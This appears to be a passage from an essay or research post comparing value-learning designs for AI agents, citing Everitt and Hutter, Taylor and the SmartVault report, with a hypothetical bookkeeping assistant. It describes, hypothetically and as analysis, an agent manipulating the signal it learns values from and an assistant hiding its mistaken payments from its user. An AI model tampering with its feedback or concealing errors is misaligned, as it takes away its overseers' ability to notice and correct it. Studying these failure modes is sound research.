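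Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent can manipulate its evidence about values whether it learns from ratings, from watching people act or from asking what to do, because all three depend on a signal. A designer who writes the values down directly avoids this problem, but still has to match every term to something in the agent's model, as with the name "John Smith". According to Taylor, the designs by Dewey and Hibbard require someone to specify how to represent states of the world, which utility functions are plausible, and how observations bear on them. Everitt and Hutter's method helps only with the last.

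Getting from the signal to its cause therefore seems about equally hard for both aims. The two sides disagree less about this than their arguments suggest. In the SmartVault report, which Christiano co-wrote, he and his colleagues list both the strawberry problem and Taylor's environmental goals as similar to their own problem. They also suggest that honest answers to quite narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very capable AI. If so, a way to read the model correctly would help with either aim.

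The aims differ more in what happens when the designers make a mistake. If Ana encodes rules for good bookkeeping and forgets about disputed invoices, the assistant will keep paying them. If it follows her, she can notice the payments and tell it to stop. This is a strong practical reason to prefer following a person, but it depends on how the assistant treats a change of instructions. A TI-considering assistant with a fixed picture of what Ana wants would have a reason to keep her from noticing the payments.
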